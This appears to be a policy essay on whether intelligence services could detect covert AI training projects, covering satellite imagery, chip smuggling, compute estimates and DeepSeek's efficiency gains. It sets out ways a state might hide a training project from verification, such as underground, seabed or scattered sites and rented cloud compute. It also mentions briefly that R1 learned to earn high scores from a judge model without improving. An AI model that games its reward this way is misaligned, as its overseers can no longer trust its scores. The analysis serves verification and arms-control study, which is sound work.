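Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because some of its cooling fans looked like coloured blurs in satellite images. Satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a fan that is turning appears this way. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw water vapour above the towers, and in May it took blurred fans and parked cars at another building as signs that it had opened. Xataka's *China tiene la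 energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, compares the 286 megawatts of cooling across four buildings, three of them in operation, with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger had 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Memphis, even before the Memphis estimate was raised.

The hub also lists a larger Chinese site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100-equivalents for this data center, also in Inner Mongolia, and says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Together the two sites hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the compute at Colossus 2.

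At least one other Chinese site may be far larger. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg story based on one unnamed person, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished and partly switched on a one-gigawatt data center at an undisclosed location. A site that size should be visible from orbit, but someone still has to find it and link it to Z.ai. It may also hold fewer chips than its power capacity allows, because China has more trouble obtaining chips than electricity.

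### Seeing capacity without seeing use

A data center can train a new model, run finished models for customers (inference), run AI agents that do research for the developer, or do all three at once in different parts of the building. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that its figures are for capacity and that a site does not necessarily serve a single training run. The sites draw on average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, but even an exact reading of power use would show only how busy the chips were, not which of these tasks they were doing.

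DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the project (TechNode 2026, again citing Bloomberg). They said the company intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. A satellite could eventually confirm the buildings and the cooling, but the images might look the same if DeepSeek later used the chips for training.

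Imagery can still rule sites out. If an intelligence service is confident that a dangerous project needs a million H100-equivalents, it can ignore a site with 80,000, unless the developer links many such sites together. But all the large sites remain possible locations. If one of the 99 data centers on the hub housed a destabilizing AI project, a state that flagged sites by size alone would also flag the 98 that didn't.

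Governments keep the performance of their reconnaissance satellites secret, so outsiders can only infer what those satellites would add to commercial images. They probably take sharper pictures than companies sell, and take them more often. According to Satellite Evolution, NATO analysts already receive SatVu's thermal data alongside ordinary and radar images, which suggests that commercial thermal images offer something their other sources do not fully supply. With frequent thermal images, an intelligence service might notice that one building stays hot all night while another cools when fewer customers are using it. The steady heat would hint at training, but a developer can also fill the quiet hours with other work.

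Second-by-second power data, from a hacked utility or an intercepted control signal, might reveal more. A large training run synchronizes thousands of chips, so their power demand can rise and fall together, unlike the demand from scattered customer requests. Batteries can smooth out these swings, and Colossus 2 has a large battery installation. Power data would help least in detecting an intelligence recursion, because AI agents doing research also run on inference. From outside, a building where they design their successors could look much like one where they write software for paying customers. A foreign intelligence service would probably need the developer's internal records, or someone who works there, to tell the two apart.

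## Chip flows and the size of project that could be hidden

Satellite pictures show only the places somebody has thought to photograph. Chip deliveries offer another way to look for data centers, because very few companies can make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce an AI treaty, notes that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors. An observer who knew how many chips had left the factories could subtract those in known data centers to get an upper limit on the size of any hidden project.

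That subtraction is hard to do accurately. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI can trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI found an error at least that large in its own figures in April 2026. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from a category called "Other", which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Even when a chip's owner is known, its use may not be, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not who uses them or where.

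### How many chips China has

The count is least certain for China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022 and buyers have found other routes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the American rules, accounts for about 220,000 of these. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them too in April 2025. Legal sales have since become a minor channel. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data center market, according to Tom's Hardware.

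Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. First, it added up public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and multiplied by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000. The agreement between the two is only moderately reassuring, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

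The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had uncovered between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with a median of 25 per cent, a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates were just as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) drew partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

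Court cases give firmer numbers for smaller quantities. The largest concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that a senior vice president and two associates got a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The defendants allegedly forged documents and set up fake equipment for auditors to count. The executive has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI estimates the whole order at about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

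Other cases follow a similar pattern. A Californian dealer is accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, which needed no American licence to buy them (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times). In response, the American government will require licences for advanced chips going to five transit countries, with an exception for American-headquartered businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

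Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a more ambiguous case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of 111,000 H100s. They may be in China or in a warehouse, or the catalogue may be incomplete. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

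C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips. It found 56 chips bought by universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. These amounts are tiny compared with the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Aggregate customs figures reveal more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who bought the servers or which buildings they are in.

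All this evidence also arrives late. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved their servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors charged them in March 2026. By then a buyer could have installed the chips and trained a model on them.

### Rented chips and Chinese ones

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors. Those are equivalent to nearly 38,000 H100s. American law currently allows such rentals, so the companies have little reason to hide them, but there is no public record of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million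 H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. That figure covers customers worldwide, so it is only a very loose upper bound on China's share.

A customer doesn't even have to send its data over a network. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there and take them home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

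Huawei is China's main domestic source of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s and less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI bases the 2026 figure on how much memory Huawei can obtain, since memory is the part in shortest supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, in an estimate quoted by the Hudson Institute. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, that is at most 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

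Foreign parts have made Huawei's production easier to follow. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile during 2026. Making chips only from Chinese parts would leave fewer records abroad, but Epoch AI thinks a shortage of Chinese memory could then keep Huawei's output at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

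| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | about 1.2 million | to end of 2025 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | to end of 2025 |
| Huawei production, Epoch AI's estimate | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Huawei production, Institute for Progress's estimate | roughly 150,000 to 400,000 | 2026 |
| Rental abroad | no firm figure | current |

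The first two rows put the compute inside China at the end of 2025 between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.3 million would fill sixteen data centers the size of Huawei's at Horinger, and it doesn't include any error in the legal and domestic count. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted chips, including those that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds, and reached about 2.7 million. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and reached 2.8 million, but had already seen the first figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the match is weak evidence that either is right.

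### What the missing chips could do

An error of a million chips matters only if a much smaller number would be enough for a dangerous project. As a rough guide, xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100-class chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, a hidden site with 100 megawatts could run about 67,000 chips.

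An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that peak. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3. The hidden site would then need:

speed = 67,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP per second

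time = 4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (2.7 × 10^19) = 1.7 × 10^7 seconds, or about 200 days

This is a rough calculation, and the result depends heavily on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar power figure for the H100, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts each. But the estimate for Horinger, which uses less efficient Huawei chips, works out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and the estimate for Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, to about 0.85. With Huawei's chips, a 100-megawatt site would take about 280 days to complete the same run, and longer if Huawei's less mature software left more of them idle. With the newer Nvidia chips, it would take about 113 days.

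Grok-3 came out in early 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. Colossus 2, at its latest estimated size, could repeat Grok-3's training in nine days. A hidden project of 100 megawatts therefore could not overtake the leading companies by compute alone. It would need better methods or another developer's model weights to start from.

Chip accounting is very unlikely to rule out a project of this size. The 67,000 chips are a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled, and the Supermicro order alone would have supplied twice that many. A secret project that used all of the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips is much less plausible. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 1,500 megawatts, more than Colossus 2 does. Somebody would probably notice a power supply that large, even if the purchases had gone undetected.

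### Ways of hiding it

A developer that took no precautions would find even 100 megawatts hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs a large cooling plant. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building looks unusual. The cooling units of a 1-megawatt data center resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt data center fits entirely in a 12-metre shipping container.

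The 10-megawatt figure comes largely from one test, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. It applies to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. The 67,000-chip project falls within that range.

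The cheapest way to hide a project is to rent from a commercial cloud, which already has the buildings, the power and many other users. At the price Tencent paid, about $80,000 per B200, the equivalent of 67,000 H100s would cost roughly $2.1 billion for the term of the contract. But the data center's operators would see one customer using some 27,000 processors for months, and a foreign provider could report the customer or cut it off. Whether the provider knows who the customer really is depends on the rules it must follow. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses American compute unless something like a know-your-customer scheme applies to cloud companies. A state could avoid foreign providers by using a domestic cloud, but this would leave less capacity for other users, and at Horinger the project would take up four-fifths of the site.

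A developer could also split the chips among smaller buildings. Eleven sites of about nine megawatts each would be just below the size that satellites reliably find. Each site would need its own building, grid connection and staff, and would give observers another chance to discover the project. If an observer had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, it would have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would still have to find enough of the others to stop the project.

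Scattered sites can easily run finished models, because each can work by itself, but training one model across them is harder. In the usual method, every site calculates a small correction to each of the model's weights, and the sites combine their corrections before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a site has to send two terabytes per step. Sending that much over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 160 seconds. The calculation may take only a fraction of that time, so the chips would mostly sit idle.

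More fibre would shorten the wait, but it would require more construction and equipment that an observer could notice. The developer can also let each site train alone for a hundred steps or more before combining the results. This cuts the traffic a hundredfold, but the copies diverge between combinations, and the finished model may be somewhat worse for the same compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect progress in such low-bandwidth training to make hidden capacity harder to control.

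Building underground hides the chips from cameras, but a hundred megawatts of heat must still escape through ventilation shafts or into a river, and the excavated rock has to go somewhere. Fordow was discovered even though it was built into a mountain. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for spotting underground construction may not be able to tell a data center from any other tunnel. They also note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state with naval reactors might power a hidden site without drawing on the grid. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger, which was built in the open, at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or nearly $4 billion per hundred megawatts. Tunnels, a reactor and concealed cooling would add to that.

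Putting a data center on the seabed would solve the cooling problem, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible there. It also finds that large runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. An observer would have the best chance of detecting a site during installation, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked by their radio transponders. A finished site would be much harder to find.

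The amount of power a developer has to hide is also falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued, a project that needs 100 megawatts now would need 39 in two years, even without better training methods.

### Putting the evidence together

Each way of hiding an AI project evades some detection methods better than others. Underground halls are hidden from cameras, but building them takes a lot of digging that could be noticed. Renting chips avoids new construction but involves a provider who may talk. *Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) argues on these grounds that a developer might mask any one sign of a large training site, but that a combination of signs makes detection feasible. The argument is theoretical and the paper offers no data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil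 et al., 2024) examines ten methods and groups them partly by how much access they need. A hostile intelligence service can count only on those that need little or no consent from the other side.

Any estimate of how likely such a service is to find a covert project, and how soon, is mostly guesswork. Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability or time, and say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies could achieve by combining every method. The figures below are therefore invented to show how the combination works.

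Suppose that a service follows chip purchases, satellite images, human sources and power data, and that these miss a hidden project with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The figure for chip purchases is close to Epoch AI's median guess that three-quarters of smuggling goes undetected. If the misses are independent, the probability that all four fail is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.17

Four mediocre sources would then find the project 83 per cent of the time. But their misses are unlikely to be independent. A developer that buys chips through front companies will probably also screen its staff and disguise its buildings. The sources also depend on one another. Satellite searches like Epoch AI's usually start from publicity, so a project that gets none may not be photographed either. And if analysts believe that a rival lacks the chips for a large project, they may explain away evidence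 from every source, much as American analysts discounted the calcium from Bitterfeld.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful, with the miss rates below. Each source, taken alone, has the same average miss rate as before.

| Source | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
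| Human sources | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Power data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| All four miss | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The service now misses 37 per cent of projects instead of 17. It catches nearly all the careless ones but misses 73 per cent of the careful ones. A government that wanted to build a dangerous system in secret would presumably be careful, so the miss rate for careful projects matters more for deterrence than the average.

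The odds of discovery fall further if the service has little time to search. Suppose the optimistic figure of 83 per cent applies to a two-year construction period, roughly what a building at Horinger takes, and the chance of discovery is the same in each month that the project remains hidden. That chance is then about 7 per cent a month, and the service has an even chance of finding the project within about nine months. If it started looking only when a 200-day training run began, it would have a 39 per cent chance of finding the project before the run ended.

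More sources also mean more false alarms. If each of the four independently flags 5 per cent of harmless sites, 19 per cent of those sites will be flagged at least once. Many sites could trigger a false alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The service could require two sources to agree before it raises the alarm. With independent errors, that would cut false alarms to 1.4 per cent of harmless sites, but it would also lower the hit rate from 83 per cent to 44 per cent.

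## DeepSeek and capability gains with no compute signature

The hidden project in the last section needed 100 megawatts because it had to repeat the training of Grok-3. A developer with better methods could match Grok-3 with less compute, and a rival relying on chip counts and satellite pictures would underestimate the developer's abilities. The best-known example is DeepSeek, which released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025.

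### What DeepSeek reported

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or less than two months. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

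At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure for xAI's first Colossus data center, the cluster would have drawn:

2,048 × 1.5 kW = 3,072 kW, or about 3 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can be used to find data centers only above about 10 megawatts. A search for large AI sites would have missed a building of this size. If the chips occupied one hall of a larger data center, they would not have been visible as a separate site.

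R1 took even less compute. DeepSeek built it by further training the base version of V3 on 512 H800s. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took about 198 hours for an experimental model called R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1 itself. Including preparing the training data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. The 512 chips would have drawn about 0.8 megawatts.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers one successful training run. It excludes all earlier research and the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested designs and data. The R1 figure excludes the cost of V3 and of experiments with a smaller model on different chips. Neither figure includes salaries or the price of the hardware.

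Some people have doubted even the chip-hours, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. A rough check is possible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (another word for weights) for each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb:

training compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that works out to 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which is about a third of the H100's peak and normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to get a similar figure of 2.5 million chip-hours. The reported cluster was therefore big enough to train V3, although no calculation can prove that DeepSeek used nothing else.

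Other developers have reported clusters of similar size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several examples.

| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Power at 1.5 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 H800 | 2.8 million | 3.1 MW |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 2,016 H800 | not given | 3.0 MW |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 512 H800 | 258,000 | 0.8 MW |
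| Apertus-70B (Swiss public project) | 4,096 H200 | about 6 million | 6.1 MW |

### The surprise in Washington

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of MAIM, uses DeepSeek's R1 as its main example of progress that monitoring would miss. It quotes the national security publication The Cipher Brief, which reported that DeepSeek's achievement had surprised many leading American AI developers, and that senior officials who had served under Biden and Trump said it had surprised them too. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had given no adequate warning.

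That inference is plausible but weak. Policymakers who say they were surprised may not have read the warnings they received, and the agencies' own assessments are secret. Secrecy on DeepSeek's side can't explain the surprise, because the company had reported V3's chip count and cost in a public paper in December, weeks before R1 shocked the financial markets.

AI Frontiers concludes that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress, and that states should also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. These advances are harder to follow from outside, since an improvement may be a few hundred lines of code.

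### Five ways to gain capability without a new building

Better training algorithms account for much of V3's low cost. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. A conventional model with the same 671 billion parameters would need about 18 times as much calculation per token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones, and arranged the work so that chips spent less time waiting for one another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train (30.84 million), used better chips, and performed no better. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta chose a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token.

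Reinforcement learning after pretraining produced R1. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them, mainly for whether the final result was correct. Each answer then received a score relative to the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent in just over eight days on 512 chips. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. When DeepSeek used another model to judge helpfulness, R1 could learn to earn high scores without improving.

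A team can also post-train a model that somebody else built. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a group led by Huawei did this to the largest version of DeepSeek V4 with about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If each chip counts as at most one H100 and draws power at the rate estimated for Horinger, the cluster would need at most about 2 megawatts. The claim comes from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. Even if it is true, it concerns the part of training that takes less compute. Chinese chips perform well when running finished models but still perform poorly in training, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

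Longer reasoning at the time of use raises performance without changing the weights. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and gave its most common answer, its accuracy rose again, to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek V4 has three settings for how long it reasons. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, comes close to the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has more time to think, though it still trails on the hardest tool-use tasks. Longer reasoning takes compute, but any data center has enough for a small number of important questions.

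In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The simplest way is to train it on the stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families to reason like R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. For V4, it first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then had a single model write its own answers and learn from the specialists' assessment of them. The computing that produced the stronger model may have taken place years earlier or in another country. Some people suspect that DeepSeek distils OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the V4 paper doesn't confirm this. A developer would be unlikely to disclose it, however. The owner of the stronger model might notice an unusual number of queries, which would be more useful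 evidence than overhead images of the customer's buildings.

Agent software is the program around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after an error. Engineers can improve it on an ordinary computer and use it with a model that is already trained. Ho, Denain and colleagues caution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that test scores often depend heavily on this software and on the compute available for each answer. An intelligence service that stole a model's weights and tested them with poor software could therefore underestimate what the developer can do with the same model.

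### How fast the compute requirement shrinks

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If it improves threefold in a year, the developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year.

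Ho and colleagues arrive at about sixfold. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of adding compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. The models in each generation shared one training recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

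The answer depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Other estimates, of 16 to 60 times a year, may partly reflect distillation, which lets a small model benefit from compute that somebody else used. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for a similar reason.

Suppose that a dangerous capability requires a 150-megawatt site today, enough for about 100,000 H100s, and that the length of the training run stays the same. After two years the requirement would be:

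power = 150 MW ÷ (annual gain)²

| Annual gain in efficiency | Power needed after two years |
|---|---|
| none | 150 MW |
| 3 times | 16.7 MW |
| 6 times | 4.2 MW |
| 16 times | 0.6 MW |
| 60 times | 0.04 MW |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the site is still just large enough for satellites to find, but at 6-fold it is too small. Chips also improve. If their performance per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, even the slower rate of algorithmic progress leaves a site of only 6.5 megawatts.

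The average rate may not apply to a small secret project. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 72 per cent of past gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Two large steps are a poor basis for predicting a smooth trend. The gains were also much greater in large training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have made training only 20 times more efficient. V3 took hundreds of millions of times more compute than that, so the figure is weak evidence about a 10-megawatt site, but it suggests that developers with less compute benefit less from new methods.

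DeepSeek V4 is a more recent test. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three times as much as V3 but only about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, an older model that V4-Pro almost certainly outperforms. Unlike the V3 paper, the V4 paper's account of the training setup gives no chip count, chip-hours or cost. If DeepSeek's chips had worked at the same rate as for V3, 6,000 of them could have finished pretraining in about eight weeks, drawing 9 megawatts. The later training stages and the research would have needed additional compute.

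V4-Flash shows a smaller reduction in compute. It uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about three-quarters of V3's compute. In DeepSeek's internal tests, its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks but did worse on some coding and mathematics tests.

### Why the largest clusters still lead

DeepSeek has shown that a developer with a small cluster can get close to the leading models, but not that it can overtake them. DeepSeek judged its V4-Pro model to be about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, and developers have little reason to exaggerate their own lag. The American companies ahead of it train on far more compute. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 2, which is far larger than the Chinese sites on Epoch AI's map.

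Large developers can also copy a published efficient method and apply it to more chips. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies would have had little reason to keep buying so much compute if efficient methods had made it unimportant.

Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas to find the few that work. DeepSeek's stated costs exclude this testing. If some methods help only in large runs, a developer may need large runs to discover them. A secret project could avoid some of the testing by reading other people's papers, but it would then depend on rivals continuing to publish.

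DeepSeek wants more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek still cannot buy the compute it needs, and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a Chinese newspaper's industry sources. The data center it plans in Inner Mongolia would hold at least 78 times as many chips as the V3 cluster. Although DeepSeek became famous for needing little compute, a data center of that size would make it much easier to see from orbit.

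V3 and R1 are also odd examples of undetectable progress, because DeepSeek published the papers and the weights. Foreign governments could download and test the models, and such openness is one of Washington's better sources of information on Chinese AI. A government hiding a dangerous project would publish nothing, but it could start from weights that others have released. Making R1 from V3 took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3, so a secret project that began with a public model could avoid most of the work and electricity use.

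### What compute can still tell an observer

Compute is most useful for judging who could be first to reach a new level of capability. The leading developers know many of the same methods, so a large difference in compute usually matters. Consider a project with a tenth of the leader's compute and no prospect of more. If it relies on better algorithms alone, it will reach the leader's present level after:

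log(10) ÷ log(3) = 2.1 years, at 3 times a year

log(10) ÷ log(6) = 1.3 years, at 6 times a year

By the time a project with less compute matches the leader's capabilities, the leader will have moved on. An intelligence service that wants to know which foreign project might reach an intelligence recursion first can therefore reasonably begin with the largest clusters, though a breakthrough could still put another project ahead. Running many AI researchers at once would also take a lot of chips, even if training them did not.

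Below the frontier, compute is a poor guide to capability. Two developers with 3-megawatt clusters may be years apart in capability, depending on their methods and on whose model they started from. Observers also can't detect gains from distillation or better agent software by measuring a cluster's size. A compute limit that seemed safe when a government set it would become too loose within a year or two unless the government kept lowering it.

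Successful deterrence would make this problem worse. If the threat of sabotage persuaded every owner of a large cluster to stop just short of the red line, smaller projects would catch up as methods kept improving. On the same assumptions, a project with a tenth of the leaders' compute could reach the line in one to two years, and one with a hundredth in roughly three to four. Intelligence services would have to look for ever smaller sites, many of them too small for satellites to find. The number of sites to watch would grow for as long as the deterrent held, though perhaps more slowly if the large companies cut back their research, or faster if AI systems took over more of it.

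## Automated AI research as the line to watch

Chip counts can show which developers have enough computing power for an intelligence recursion, but MAIM's proponents want states to respond when a developer starts one. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion, which is fully autonomous, from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls much the same thing recursive self-improvement and says the company has not reached it yet.

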